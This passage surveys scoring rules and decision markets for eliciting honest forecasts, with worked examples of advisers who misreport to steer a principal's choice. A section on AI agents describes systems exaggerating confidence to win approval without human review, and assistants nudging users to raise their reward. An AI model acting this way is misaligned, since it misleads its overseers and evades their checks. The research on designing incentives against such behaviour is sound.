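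A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, so G(q) = G(1 − q). If the rule is also strictly proper, G decreases between q = 0 and q = 0.5, and the rule fails. Robert Winkler had designed asymmetric rules that let the principal place G's lowest point at any c between 0 and 1, but G still decreases between 0 and c, and Othman and Sandholm showed that these rules fail too. A rule does work if G is strictly convex and rises everywhere. One example is G(q) = q², which comes from a score of 2p − p² after a success and −p² after a failure. Under this rule, the expert in the example above expects 0.25 from honesty and 0.0625 from getting the worse action chosen.

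The rule guarantees that the expert will lead the principal to the best action and forecast that action accurately, but the expert can report anything for the other actions as long as the numbers are low enough. Othman and Sandholm call this kind of rule *quasi-strictly proper*. Such a rule may be enough for a principal who only wants to act well. However, the payment is the ordinary penalty (p − y)² with a bonus of 1 for success, so the expert is paid partly for results.

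### Hanson's decision markets

A principal often wants to consult several experts. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed the *decision market*, a set of prediction markets with one for each possible action. Traders in each market forecast what will happen if the principal takes that action. The principal reads the forecasts, takes an action, settles the market for that action and cancels the rest.

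Theorists usually study a version in which experts give forecasts in turn, and each expert earns the score of its own forecast minus the score of the one before it. An expert therefore profits only by improving on the market's previous forecast. When the payments are added together, the intermediate scores cancel, so the principal pays only the difference between the last score and the first, however many experts take part.

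*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who must hire one of two developers. The market forecast is a 60% chance that developer A would finish the project on time and an 80% chance that developer B would. An expert believes the right numbers are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports those numbers, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for B has not improved. If the expert reports 70% for A but less than 70% for B, the manager hires A, the worse developer. Under the log score, the expert then expects to earn 0.7 log(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.4), or about 0.022.

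Bad news can have the same effect. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), a market puts the chance of profit at two-thirds for an investment in solar energy and two-fifths for one in wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. The expert is rewarded for correcting the solar estimate only if the company invests in solar, so it reports one third for solar and zero for wind, and the company chooses solar. The expert's expected reward under the quadratic rule is 2/9. An honest report would earn it nothing, because the company would choose wind, where the expert has no correction to make.

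A score that rises with the chance of success can keep a single expert honest, but this fails in a decision market, where the principal rewards each expert with their own score minus the previous expert's. Any bonus for success appears in both scores and cancels. Only the improvement in accuracy is left, and that can always be larger for an inferior action. Othman and Sandholm proved that under the max rule, no scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy in a decision market.

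They also found a lie that is harder for others to undo than understating the better option's chance. Suppose the expert believes that A has a 79% chance, while the market forecasts are still 60% for A and 80% for B. The expert can report 81% for A. Overstating A's chance lowers the expert's score by about 0.001, but getting A hired earns it about 0.082. A later expert with the same beliefs who returns A to 79% gets B hired and earns nothing. If the first expert had instead understated B's chance, the later one could have restored B to 80%, had B hired and profited at the first expert's expense.

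### Paying more for unlikely actions

The repair by Chen and colleagues has two parts. The principal chooses its action at random, with probabilities that may depend on the final forecasts but are never zero. It then divides the score by the probability it gave to the action it took. If d_a is the probability of action a, P_a the forecast for it and s an ordinary strictly proper rule, the score is

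s(P_a, o) / d_a

when outcome o follows action a. This is *inverse-probability weighting*. For an expert whose true beliefs are Q, the expected score is

Σ_a d_a Σ_o Q(o | a) × s(P_a, o)/d_a = Σ_a Σ_o Q(o | a) × s(P_a, o).

The probabilities d_a cancel, leaving the sum of the scores the expert would expect if every action were carried out and each had its own prediction market. Shifting the decision doesn't change this total, and each term is highest when the expert reports its belief about that action, so honesty is strictly best.

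In the hiring example, suppose the manager hires the developer with the higher forecast with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An honest expert then expects to earn 0.1 × 0.022/0.1 = 0.022 for its information about A, even though the manager will probably hire B. If the expert lowers its forecast for B to just under 70%, it still expects 0.022 for A but loses about 0.026 because its forecast for B is inaccurate.

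Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be graded, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the mark by that chance.

V(x), from the condition set at the start, is therefore the same however the adviser steers the choice between actions. The cancellation doesn't cover an adviser that can also change what would happen under an action, for instance by talking to developer A before the manager decides. Such an adviser still expects a higher score if it makes the outcome more predictable. Honesty is also the best strategy only when each forecast is considered alone. An expert who can trade several times may mislead the others first and profit later by correcting them, which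 is also a problem in ordinary prediction markets.

Getting honest forecasts of all the actions requires randomising. A decision rule has *full support* if it gives every action a probability above zero whatever the forecasts. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can be strictly proper if and only if its decision rule has full support. To see why full support is necessary, suppose the rule gives action k a probability of zero for some final forecasts, and take two experts who disagree only about k. Action k will not happen, so any given report has the same expected score for both experts, and the same reports are best for both. But strict propriety requires each expert's own belief to be their only best report, which is impossible because their beliefs differ. This holds for any payment formula, since the proof does not depend on which one is used.

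The theorem has a small exception. With a single expert, the decision rule may exclude actions after certain forecasts. But Chen and colleagues show in the 2014 paper that arbitrarily close to each such forecast there are others after which every action remains possible. They doubt that the exception has any practical use.

### What randomising costs

The principal can make the probability of a bad action as small as it likes, but the payments grow as that probability shrinks. The table below gives the figures under the log score for the expert who raises A from 60% to 70% and agrees with the market about B. The expert's expected payment is 0.022 in every row.

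| Probability of hiring A | Chance that the project finishes on time | Payment if A finishes on time | Payment if A is late | Standard deviation of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.31 | −0.58 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.790 | 1.54 | −2.88 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.799 | 15.4 | −28.8 | 2.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.7999 | 154 | −288 | 6.44 |

In the last row, the expert earns nothing 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise either wins 154 or owes 288. The proof assumes an expert who cares only about the average payoff, but a person who dislikes risk would refuse the contract or hedge the forecast. A machine learner that does maximise the average would still need a very large number of rounds to learn what an honest forecast of A is worth.

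The principal takes the other side of these bets, and Chen and colleagues prove that its worst-case loss has no upper limit if the decision rule lets the probability of any action come arbitrarily close to zero. They suggest starting from a budget. For each action, the principal works out the largest payment it might owe before weighting and divides it by the budget. The result is the smallest probability it can give that action while staying within budget, and any probability left over goes to the favourite. With the forecasts in the table and a budget of 10, the manager would have to hire A at least 1.5% of the time. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes an insurance scheme that passes the market creator's risk to a third party better able to bear it, though the insurer needs a lot of capital. Letting people trade contracts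 instead of reporting probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), traders expect the same payoff as under the scoring rule, though their actual payoffs can differ.

The manager must also commit to following the draw. A manager who has just read that B is better must sometimes hire A anyway, and Chen and colleagues admit that this is "simply not credible behavior". The manager may settle the probabilities after seeing the forecasts, because the experts don't need to know the exact decision rule in advance. They only need to trust that it gives every candidate a nonzero chance of being hired. But once the draw has gone against the favourite, the manager has every reason to ignore the result.

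Cheating harms the experts' incentives in the hiring example only if the manager does a lot of it. Suppose the manager announces probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, pays accordingly, and secretly overrules some of the draws that go against the forecasts. The expert's information about A is then worth less than it should be while B is the favourite, and more than it should be once A is the favourite. If the manager overrules more than about two in five of these draws, the expert does better by reporting about 74% for both developers, with A slightly ahead, than by telling the truth.

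The same arithmetic explains why the principal must know the probability of each action. It knows these probabilities when it draws the action itself, but not when the "action" is the response of a parliament or a crowd of drivers, because nobody has set them. Boeken and colleagues point out that the weighting then needs an unbiased estimate of the inverse probability, and they don't know whether one exists. The divergence payment described earlier avoids this requirement but needs repeated outcomes for each action. A draw that the principal controls also rules out a hidden common cause of the action and the outcome.

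How much the principal loses by randomising depends on the decision. When the options are similar and the choice recurs, as with two versions of a web page, a company may already be randomising and would lose little more. For a single irreversible choice, the principal would have to exclude any ruinous option, because randomising might select it, and would then get no honest forecast of how ruinous it would be.

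### What learning agents do in these markets

The theory describes the best possible report, which a trained system may not find. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, put simple learning agents into simulated decision markets. The principal must pick one of two urns and hopes for a "red" one, in which two thirds of the balls are red, rather than the other type, in which one third are. Each agent draws a ball from an urn, uses its colour to revise the forecasts for both urns, and passes them on. The agents start with random weights and adjust them in small steps to raise their scores.

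Wang and Pfeiffer first had the principal pick the favourite urn with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and weight the scores accordingly. Whether the market had 3, 5, 9 or 15 agents, they learned to report almost exactly what a perfect statistician would. The principal still did worse than a statistician free to choose the best urn every time, because one pick in ten went to the less promising urn.

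They then switched to the max rule. A single agent working alone still learned to be honest in most runs, although lying would have earned it a higher score. In other runs it learned to underreport selectively. After drawing a red ball from the first urn, it lowered its forecast for the second so that the principal would open the first, which it had information about. It never learned to do the same after drawing a blue ball. A blue ball makes the first urn look worse, so the agent would have to lower its forecast for the second much further to change the decision, and a lie too small to do that only makes the forecast less accurate. An agent that learns in small steps therefore doesn't reach the larger lie that would work.

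With three agents and the max rule, the first agent learned to overstate the chance of red for both urns. The principal opens whichever urn looks best after all three reports, and that urn is red more often than an average one, so raising both forecasts brings the one that is scored closer to the truth. The later agents corrected the overstatement, and the final forecasts were about as accurate as under the randomised rule, but the first agent received by far the largest share of the rewards.

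So a market with bad incentives can still produce good advice, at least with these agents. Each had a dozen adjustable weights, and many reported honestly because profitable false reports were hard to find by trial and error. That difficulty is weak protection against a system that can work out a profitable false report directly from the payment rule.

### Forecasting something the principal can always check

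The adviser steers because its score depends on the action taken. A principal can break this link by scoring the forecasts against something it will observe whichever action it takes. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) considers a company choosing between two product lines. The company has a private, imperfect signal about one of them, such as the result of a small test. It asks experts to forecast this signal and scores them against it, so its decision doesn't affect their scores. It then combines their forecasts with the signal and picks the better product without randomising.

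In simulations, three agents and a principal that was also learning took about five million steps to perform as well as a statistician with access to all the signals.

The scheme requires a signal that is correlated with success. The principal must keep it hidden until the forecasts are in, and the experts must think that it could concern any of the options. Wang and Pfeiffer also assume that, given the product's true quality, the experts' signals and the principal's are independent draws of the same kind. An expert who knows something that the signal can't reflect earns nothing by revealing it. If an adviser can influence the signal, the scheme again rewards it for influencing what it is scored against.

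The incentives are also weaker. Suppose that each signal is right two times in three and both products start at even odds. An expert with a favourable signal about a product believes that it will succeed with probability 2/3, but that the company's own signal about it will be favourable with probability only 5/9. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 5/9 instead of 1/2 raises the expert's expected score by 0.006 when the company's signal concerns that product. If the expert forecast success instead and the company could always check the outcome, reporting 2/3 instead of 1/2 would raise the expected score by 0.056, nine times as much.

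A principal with no signal of its own can get one from the experts. It can give one expert a share of its profits in return for that expert's signal and have the other experts forecast that signal. Or it can set aside two experts and reward them for agreeing with each other, with a penalty, based on earlier tasks, for agreeing blindly. Both methods fail if the experts who supply the signal collude with those who forecast it.

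### Reporting at the same time

In a decision market each expert sees the forecasts so far, and the last one can work out exactly what the principal will do. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) describes a scheme that prevents this. A lender in a poor region asks members of a community how likely their neighbours are to repay a loan, and each recommender reports without seeing the other reports. The lender takes a weighted average for each borrower and lends to those with the highest averages. The decision is deterministic, but as far as each recommender knows, any borrower might get a loan and any report might change who does. This uncertainty serves the same purpose as the principal's randomising in a decision market. The full-support theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the final forecasts may be known.

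Secrecy alone does not keep recommenders honest if the lender has fewer loans than borrowers and rewards only accuracy. In one of York and colleagues' examples, three recommenders assess two borrowers for one loan. One recommender gives the first borrower a 40% chance of repaying and the second 85%. The other two prefer the first borrower, whose average across all three is slightly higher. Under an accuracy score designed for lenders with ample funds, the dissenting recommender expects to score 0.07 if it reports honestly. If it reports zero for the first borrower, the loan goes to the second and its expected score rises to 0.17.

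Their solution borrows from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, in which each participant pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. A recommender receives a fixed amount, equal to its weight in the average, whenever a borrower who got a loan repays. If its report changes who gets a loan, it also pays a charge equal to the others' loss from the change, calculated from their own reports. In the example, each weight is one third. An honest report leaves the loan with the first borrower and earns the recommender an expected 0.4/3, or 0.133. Moving the loan to the second borrower would earn it an expected 0.85/3, or 0.283, but the charge of 0.167 would reduce this to 0.117.

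With these payments, no recommender can gain by lying, even one who learns the other reports. Honesty is strictly better only if the recommender is unsure what the others will report. York and colleagues assume that the others' beliefs could be anything and require that no single report have too much weight. If the lender wants a repayment chance of at least 80%, every weight must be below 0.2, so the lender needs at least six recommenders.

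This makes the method hard to use with one adviser, or with several copies of the same AI model that can predict one another's reports. York and colleagues also do not solve the problem of collusion. The lenders they spoke to raised this problem themselves, because recommenders may misreport to help their friends.

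## What if the adviser is paid by results, or has its own stake in the decision?

A principal that refuses to randomise can ask the expert for one recommendation and a prediction of what will happen if it follows the advice, rather than a forecast for every action. Oesterheld and Conitzer study this arrangement in *Decision Scoring Rules*. The principal always takes the recommended action, observes the outcome, and pays the expert using a *decision scoring rule*, a formula that depends on the prediction and the outcome. The rule is proper if the expert can do no better than recommend the action that is best for the principal and predict its result honestly.

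An ordinary accuracy score fails this test. Suppose the principal pays the expert the quadratic score, 2pᵢ − Σpⱼ². The best action leads to one of m equally likely outcomes, and a second action leads to a bad outcome for certain. An honest prediction has an expected score of 1/m for the best action and 1 for the bad one. With ten possible outcomes, the expert earns ten times as much by recommending the bad action and accurately predicting its result.

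### What the principal can learn

The principal has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a proper rule can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest about the recommended action's expected utility, but not about any other feature of its results, such as the variance or the probability of a particular outcome.

To see why, let W(P) be what an honest expert expects to earn when the recommended action leads to outcomes with probabilities P. If P has even slightly higher expected utility than Q, W(P) must be at least W(Q), or the expert would recommend the worse action. Since W is convex, it can jump only at the extremes, so two actions with the same expected utility must have the same W.

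Now suppose the truth is P and the expert reports a different distribution with the same expected utility. As with any scoring rule, the expected score for a fixed report is a linear function of the truth that never exceeds W and equals W where the report is true. Across distributions with the same expected utility, W is constant. A linear function that never exceeds a constant, but reaches it anywhere other than the edge of that set, must equal it throughout, so the false report earns exactly as much as the honest one. For example, an expert who knows that a plan will earn 50 loses nothing by forecasting 0, 50 and 100 with equal probability.

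With two outcomes, the limit does no harm, because the expected utility determines the probability. The principal can still pay for accuracy about anything the advice doesn't affect. For example, if the principal has private evidence, it can ask the adviser for a recommendation for each thing the evidence might show, and pay a separate quadratic score for a forecast of the evidence.

### Selling shares in the project

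Oesterheld and Conitzer then work out what all the proper rules look like. Leaving aside the private evidence and some edge cases, the payment is

f(μ̂)y − g(μ̂),

where μ̂ is the expected utility that the expert reports and y is the utility that the principal actually obtains. The expert in effect buys f(μ̂) shares in the principal's project for a total price of g(μ̂), and each share pays 1 per unit of utility. The number of shares can't be negative and can't fall as μ̂ rises. The price list must be the same whatever action the expert recommends.

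If utilities are positive, the simplest payment rule that reveals the expected utility pays the expert μ̂y − μ̂²/2, where μ̂ is the expected utility the expert reports and y is the utility that results. This is equivalent to letting the expert buy any number μ̂ of shares that each pay y, with the price of a further share equal to the number already bought. Suppose the best plan has an expected utility of 6 and another plan has 4.

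| Shares bought | Total price | Expected profit if the expert recommends the best plan | Expected profit if it recommends the other plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 6 | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| 8 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

In every row the expert earns more by recommending the best plan, since each share is then worth 6 instead of 4. The expert stops buying when the next share would cost more than 6, so the principal can tell from the size of the purchase what the expert thinks the plan is worth. (Doubling this payment gives 2μ̂y − μ̂². If y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is the rule that kept a single expert's advice honest under the max rule.) A principal who only wants good advice can give the expert a fixed number of shares, but then the principal learns nothing about how good the plan is.

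The principal learns only one number about one action, which is much less than it would learn under the randomised rule of Chen and colleagues. But it never has to take an action it believes is inferior.

### Several experts and the ban on short-selling

In an ordinary prediction market, a trader who thinks the price is too high can bet against the event. Suppose traders forecast whether a product launch will succeed, and an expert lowers the market price from 0.6 to 0.3. If the principal pays the expert the difference between the new and old scores under the rule 2py − p², the expert gains 0.27 if the launch fails and loses 0.33 if it succeeds. The expert now holds a negative number of shares, called a short position.

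Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a market for advice can't, in general, let experts profit when the project goes badly. An expert with a short position would want the principal to choose the worst action available. If the other experts' information leaves open every possible belief about the actions, the payments to each expert must form a proper decision scoring rule, which means that no expert can hold a negative number of shares.

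The same result rules out paying experts according to how much they change the principal's mind. Two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected utility, given what the others know, must earn the same expected payment, even if one overturns the decision and the other confirms it. An expert who turns out to have nothing useful to add can still expect a positive payment. Oesterheld and Conitzer see only one way around this, which is to set each expert's pay in advance, based on how much the principal would pay to learn what that expert knows.

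The ban has exceptions when one expert's report alone settles the decision. In one example, the first expert sometimes knows the best action for certain, and the principal then takes that action whatever anyone else reports. The second expert can't affect the decision in that case, so the principal can safely pay it for accuracy alone.

### Adding a small reward for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues found a way to get a full forecast of the recommended action without randomising. The principal pays the expert the utility obtained, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds a strictly proper score multiplied by a small number Δ:

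U + Δ × S.

Here S also lies between 0 and 1, and the principal must know that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ. Steering towards a worse but more predictable action can then raise the accuracy part of the score by at most Δ, and it lowers the utility part by more than Δ. The expert therefore recommends the best action, and only an honest forecast of that action then maximises the score.

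For example, a gamble pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a safe plan pays 0.25 for certain. With Δ = 0.2 and a quadratic score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, honest forecasts have an expected accuracy score of 0.75 for the gamble and 1 for the safe plan. The expert earns 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 on average for recommending the gamble and 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 for recommending the safe plan. But if the safe plan pays 0.48, recommending it earns 0.68, so the expert recommends it because its result is easier to predict, even though the gamble pays more on average.

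This doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, which concerns rules that work whatever the expert believes. Their argument depends on comparing actions whose expected utilities are almost equal, and the known gap excludes those cases. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a principal might assume such a gap for a high-risk, high-reward choice such as a risky operation. If the expected utilities may be close, Δ has to be tiny, and the expert has little reason to forecast carefully.

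### Experts who can change the outcome

So far the expert has influenced the outcome only by giving advice. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, consider experts who can also act. A prediction market on terrorist attacks may encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on a product launch may encourage sabotage. They characterise the proper scoring rules that give no reward for actions that harm the principal, and call such rules *principal-aligned*. Cai, Mahdian and colleagues (2018) point out in *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* that the principal in this model makes no decision and only observes what happens and pays.

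When the only outcomes are success and failure, a forecaster who has reported a probability p of success scores G′(p) higher after success than after failure, where G(p) is the expected score for honestly reporting p. The forecaster therefore never gains from sabotage if G never slopes downwards. The ordinary quadratic rule does not meet this condition. An employee who honestly gives a launch a 0.3 chance of success expects a score of −0.42, and can raise it to −0.18 by making sure that the launch fails. Under the rule 2py − p², where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, sabotage would lower the same employee's expected score by 0.18.

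Shi and colleagues prove that with n experts, an aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay roughly n times as much as one that isn't aligned. This may be because, as in the launch market above, subtracting the previous expert's score keeps payments low but also gives the expert who lowered the forecast a short position. In that market, the expert expects to gain 0.09 by leaving the launch alone and 0.27 by wrecking it.

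A principal could always cut its costs by paying experts almost nothing, so a comparison of costs must hold fixed how much the experts can gain by forecasting. In an erratum, Shi and colleagues define a rule as providing incentive c if, for every constant report that ignores the evidence, there are beliefs under which an expert earns at least c more by reporting honestly than by giving that constant report.

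Principal-aligned rules still reward influence that raises the principal's utility, but not influence that lowers it. For a product launch, this is what the company wants.

### Experts who care about the decision

An expert may also want a particular decision for reasons unrelated to its fee. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park but rent a banquet hall instead if rain is likely. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

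Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 0.5, and the forecaster believes it is 0.35. Under the penalty (p − y)², reporting 0.5 instead of 0.35 raises the forecaster's expected penalty by 0.15², or 0.0225. If the kickback is worth 0.04, the forecaster does better by lying.

Boutilier proposes deducting the expert's own benefit from its pay. The mayor announces a proper scoring rule and subtracts 0.04 whenever she rents the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so only the score influences the report. Boutilier proves that every proper payment in this setting is a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. The mayor needn't reveal her threshold in advance, as long as the forecaster can check afterwards which decision she took.

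The deduction may leave an honest expert worse off than if it had stayed silent. To ensure that the expert always takes part, the principal has to raise the expert's total to what it would have got from its favourite decision. This costs nothing if the two want the same decisions, but can cost a lot if they want opposite ones. Boutilier advises principals to choose experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are well aligned with the principal's.

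The remedy also requires the principal to know what each decision is worth to the expert. If it knows each value only to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain up to 2δ by lying, or up to δ if the principal consistently uses, for example, the bottom of each range. Under the mayor's penalty, the expert loses the square of the lie's size, so even a δ of 0.01 could make it worthwhile to misreport by as much as 0.1. The damage is limited because such a lie changes the decision only when the true probability is near the threshold, where the mayor has little preference between the venues.

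### Reports that earn an AI more autonomy

A coding agent that reports 92% confidence in a change may get permission to make it without human review. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an AI system rewarded both for accurate confidence reports and for completing the tasks it gets permission to do. If its true chance of success is p, the bar for approval is r, and approval is worth k relative to the weight on accuracy, then under the quadratic penalty it exaggerates whenever

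k > (r − p)².

Under their trilemma, such a system can't always choose the most useful action, always report its true chance of success, and always get approval, if the chance of success on some tasks falls below the bar for approval. It can achieve any two of these by giving up the third, so it can ask for permission when it is unsure, exaggerate, or choose easier tasks. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, since an honest report below the bar doesn't clear it. A more informative result is that, for a broad class of randomised policies under the quadratic penalty, gradient-based reinforcement learning moves away from honest reports as soon as approval carries any reward, even if the system never reasons about deceiving anyone. All five of the researchers' hypotheses held in an experiment with 540 configurations, which sampled several outputs from a language model and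 kept the highest-scoring one. Selecting outputs in this way is a weaker test than training on the reward.

Boutilier's deduction would restore honesty here by subtracting the value of approval from the system's score whenever the principal approves a task. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) consider a principal that can't do this because the scoring was fixed earlier, for example by a training pipeline. It can raise the bar for approval instead. Suppose it wants to approve every task with at least a 0.4 chance of success, and approval is worth k = 0.09 to the system. It sets the bar at 0.4 + √0.09 = 0.7. A system with a 0.5 chance of success then reports 0.7 and gets approval, because the quadratic penalty for exaggerating is only 0.04. For a system with a 0.35 chance, the penalty would be 0.1225, so it reports honestly and the principal turns it down. The principal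 approves exactly the right tasks, although many of the reports are false and would mislead anyone who took them at face value. With the same 0.4 threshold, even a bar of 1 is too low if k exceeds 0.36. The principal must also know k, and a single bar may not work if approval is worth more on some tasks than on others.

Another remedy is to have a separate model, a critic, report the chance of success, and to reward the critic only for accuracy. Lovén and colleagues assume that the critic has all the information the acting system has. The developer must also be able to score the critic on tasks it blocks. If a blocked task produces no outcome, the critic's decisions again determine which of its forecasts are tested, and it may block tasks because they are hard to predict.

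### A measure the adviser can't alter

Paying an expert in shares removes the predictability gain, because an honest expert's expected pay then depends only on expected utility. But it rewards anything that raises the utility figure, including a change in how the principal or the user values the result. If the assistant that can push users towards plan A holds one share in the user's satisfaction, it still gains the full 3.15 from the increase in satisfaction. If it can buy shares on the schedule in the table, the push raises its expected profit from about 20.5 to 45.6, because it buys more shares when it expects satisfaction to be high.

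*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) rewards a recommendation according to its value to the principal, judged against an outside record of the outcome. The method assumes that the advice doesn't affect this record. A company's audited profits may come close enough to meeting this assumption if the adviser has no influence over the accounts, but a user's satisfaction doesn't if the adviser is also talking to the user. A measure of utility learned from that user's feedback would have the same problem.

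## Can competition between predictors cancel the gain from influence?

A principal who rewards a single adviser for accuracy has to take some actions at random, and one who rewards it for results has to measure how good the results are. Hudson found a way to avoid both, at least in theory, by using two or more predictors with the same information and rewarding each for being more accurate than the others.

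Hudson's 2025 version of the paper gives the example of an intensive-care ward. For one type of patient, the chance of death is 90% with ordinary care and 20% with extra care. The ward asks for a forecast under each kind of care and chooses the one with the lower forecast. Suppose it scores a single predictor with the quadratic penalty (p − y)², where y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not. If the predictor is honest, the patient gets extra care and the expected penalty is 0.16. If it instead forecasts a 95% chance of death with extra care, the ward chooses ordinary care and the expected penalty falls to 0.09.

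### Subtracting the rivals' scores

Under zero-sum scoring, predictor i receives

s(pᵢ, o) − (the average of s(pⱼ, o) over the other predictors j),

where pᵢ is its forecast for the action the principal took, o is the outcome, and s is an ordinary strictly proper rule that treats all outcomes alike. Added together, these payments always come to zero.

With the quadratic penalty, a predictor who reports p when the truth is q expects to pay (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second part, the loss from uncertainty, is the same for every predictor, so the subtraction removes it. With two predictors, the first expects

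(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

If both predictors know q and report it, each has an expected reward of zero, whichever kind of care the patient gets. Making the outcome easier or harder to predict changes both their scores by the same amount. Boeken and colleagues' divergence payment also removes the uncertainty term, but it needs two independent outcomes under the same forecast, while competition with a rival who knows q needs only one.

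The formula predates this use. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, studied payments among several forecasters of the same event. Their competitive scoring rules centre each forecaster's payment on the average payment to the others. They intended these rules for betting and surveys with a fixed budget.

The principal has to pay the margin between the scores rather than a prize for coming first. *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* shows that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards zero or one. If the true probability is 0.6 and the rival reports it, a forecaster who reports 0.7 wins outright six times in ten, which is better than the tie they would get by also reporting 0.6. Under the margin payment, the same exaggeration loses 0.01 on average.

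### Why the principal gets the best action

With several predictors, the best report for one can depend on what the others report. An *equilibrium* is a set of reports in which no predictor can raise its expected score by changing only its own report. Hudson extends Othman and Sandholm's term *quasi-strictly proper* to this setting. A scoring rule and decision rule together are quasi-strictly proper if two conditions hold. First, honest reporting by every predictor is an equilibrium. Second, in every equilibrium, the principal takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, every predictor forecasts that action honestly, and no predictor can gain by lying about the other actions.

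The *optimistic-max* decision rule achieves this. For each action, the principal believes the forecast it likes best. It then takes the action that looks best on those forecasts. In the ward, this means believing the lower chance of death. The table shows the first predictor's expected score for some combinations of reports; the second predictor's expected score is the negative of the first's.

| First predictor's forecasts (ordinary, extra care) | Second predictor's forecasts (ordinary, extra care) | Care given | First predictor's expected score |
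|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.2 | Extra | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.95 | 0.9, 0.2 | Extra | −0.5625 |
| 0.9, 0.95 | 0.9, 0.95 | Ordinary | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.2 | Ordinary | −0.64 |

In the third row, both predictors give the dishonest report that raised a single predictor's score, and the patient gets the worse care. But this is not an equilibrium, because either predictor could switch to reporting honestly, which would get the patient extra care and win 0.5625 from the other predictor.

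In the general proof, an honest predictor's expected score is never below zero, whatever the principal does, because no rival's report can be more accurate in expectation than the truth. The scores sum to zero, so every predictor's expected score is zero in equilibrium. A set of reports that would let any predictor get an expected score above zero is therefore not an equilibrium.

Suppose first that a predictor forecasts a better outcome for some action than the best action would really produce. The principal then takes an action that at least one predictor has overrated. Another predictor can report the truth about that action without changing the decision, because the principal still believes the more optimistic forecast. The honest predictor expects a score above zero, so no equilibrium contains such an exaggerated forecast.

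Now suppose one predictor makes the best action look worse than it is. Another predictor can report the truth. The principal believes the more favorable forecast and, since nothing else looks as good, takes that action. The honest predictor wins again. In equilibrium, then, no predictor understates the value of the best action or overstates the value of an alternative, and the principal takes the best action.

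The second step depends on the ward believing the more optimistic forecast. If it believed the more pessimistic one, a single honest report could no longer get extra care for the patient in the third row of the table. A dissenter would also have to lie, by putting the chance of death under ordinary care above 95%.

Forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong. The only limit is that a predictor may lose if its forecast is very wrong, because a rival could oversell the action, get the principal to take it and still be more accurate. How much this protects the principal depends on the scoring rule. Under the log score, a predictor can't safely forecast certain death under ordinary care, because its expected loss would be infinite if a rival got the ward to choose ordinary care. Under the quadratic rule, it can safely make that forecast, because a rival would have to put the chance of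 death below 20% to change the ward's choice, which would be further from the truth.

### Other ways to use the forecasts

A principal that receives conflicting forecasts may not want to discard any of them. Hudson proves that it can average them instead if there are two predictors and its preferences satisfy the *independence axiom*. This axiom requires that if the principal prefers a to b, it also prefers a mixture of a and c to a mixture of b and c in the same proportions. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axiom.

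With more predictors, averaging their forecasts can fail. Suppose the best action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, but all six predictors report 0 for the best action and 0.25 for the other. A single dissenter can raise the best action's average to at most 1/6 and lower the other's only to about 0.21, so the principal still takes the worse action and no predictor can gain by telling the truth alone. Several predictors could break this equilibrium by acting together. The principal can also avoid it by picking one predictor at random and following its forecasts, which gives an honest dissenter a one-in-six chance of deciding the action and winning.

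The principal may also want accurate forecasts for actions it doesn't take, for example to train another model on them. It could commit to taking an action the predictors disagree about whenever there is one. In theory, every forecast is then honest and the principal ends up with the best action. But the slightest noise in the forecasts would make the predictors disagree, and the principal would then choose among actions without regard to how good they are.

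Partial randomisation is less fragile. Chen and colleagues' principal had to give every action some chance, including ruinous ones. With zero-sum scoring, the principal can restrict randomisation to actions it finds acceptable and still get strictly honest forecasts for all of them. In equilibrium, it chooses each action with the same probability as it would if it knew the truth. The theorem requires the decision rule to respond sensibly to changes in forecasts. For instance, a better forecast for an action must not cause the principal to exclude it.

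The predictors have nothing to gain from the choice of action, so the principal doesn't divide their scores by the actions' probabilities. This keeps the scores small, but it also weakens the incentive to report accurately about unlikely actions. A misreport that would lower a predictor's score by 0.04 if the principal took the action lowers it by only 0.0004 on average if the principal takes that action one time in a hundred.

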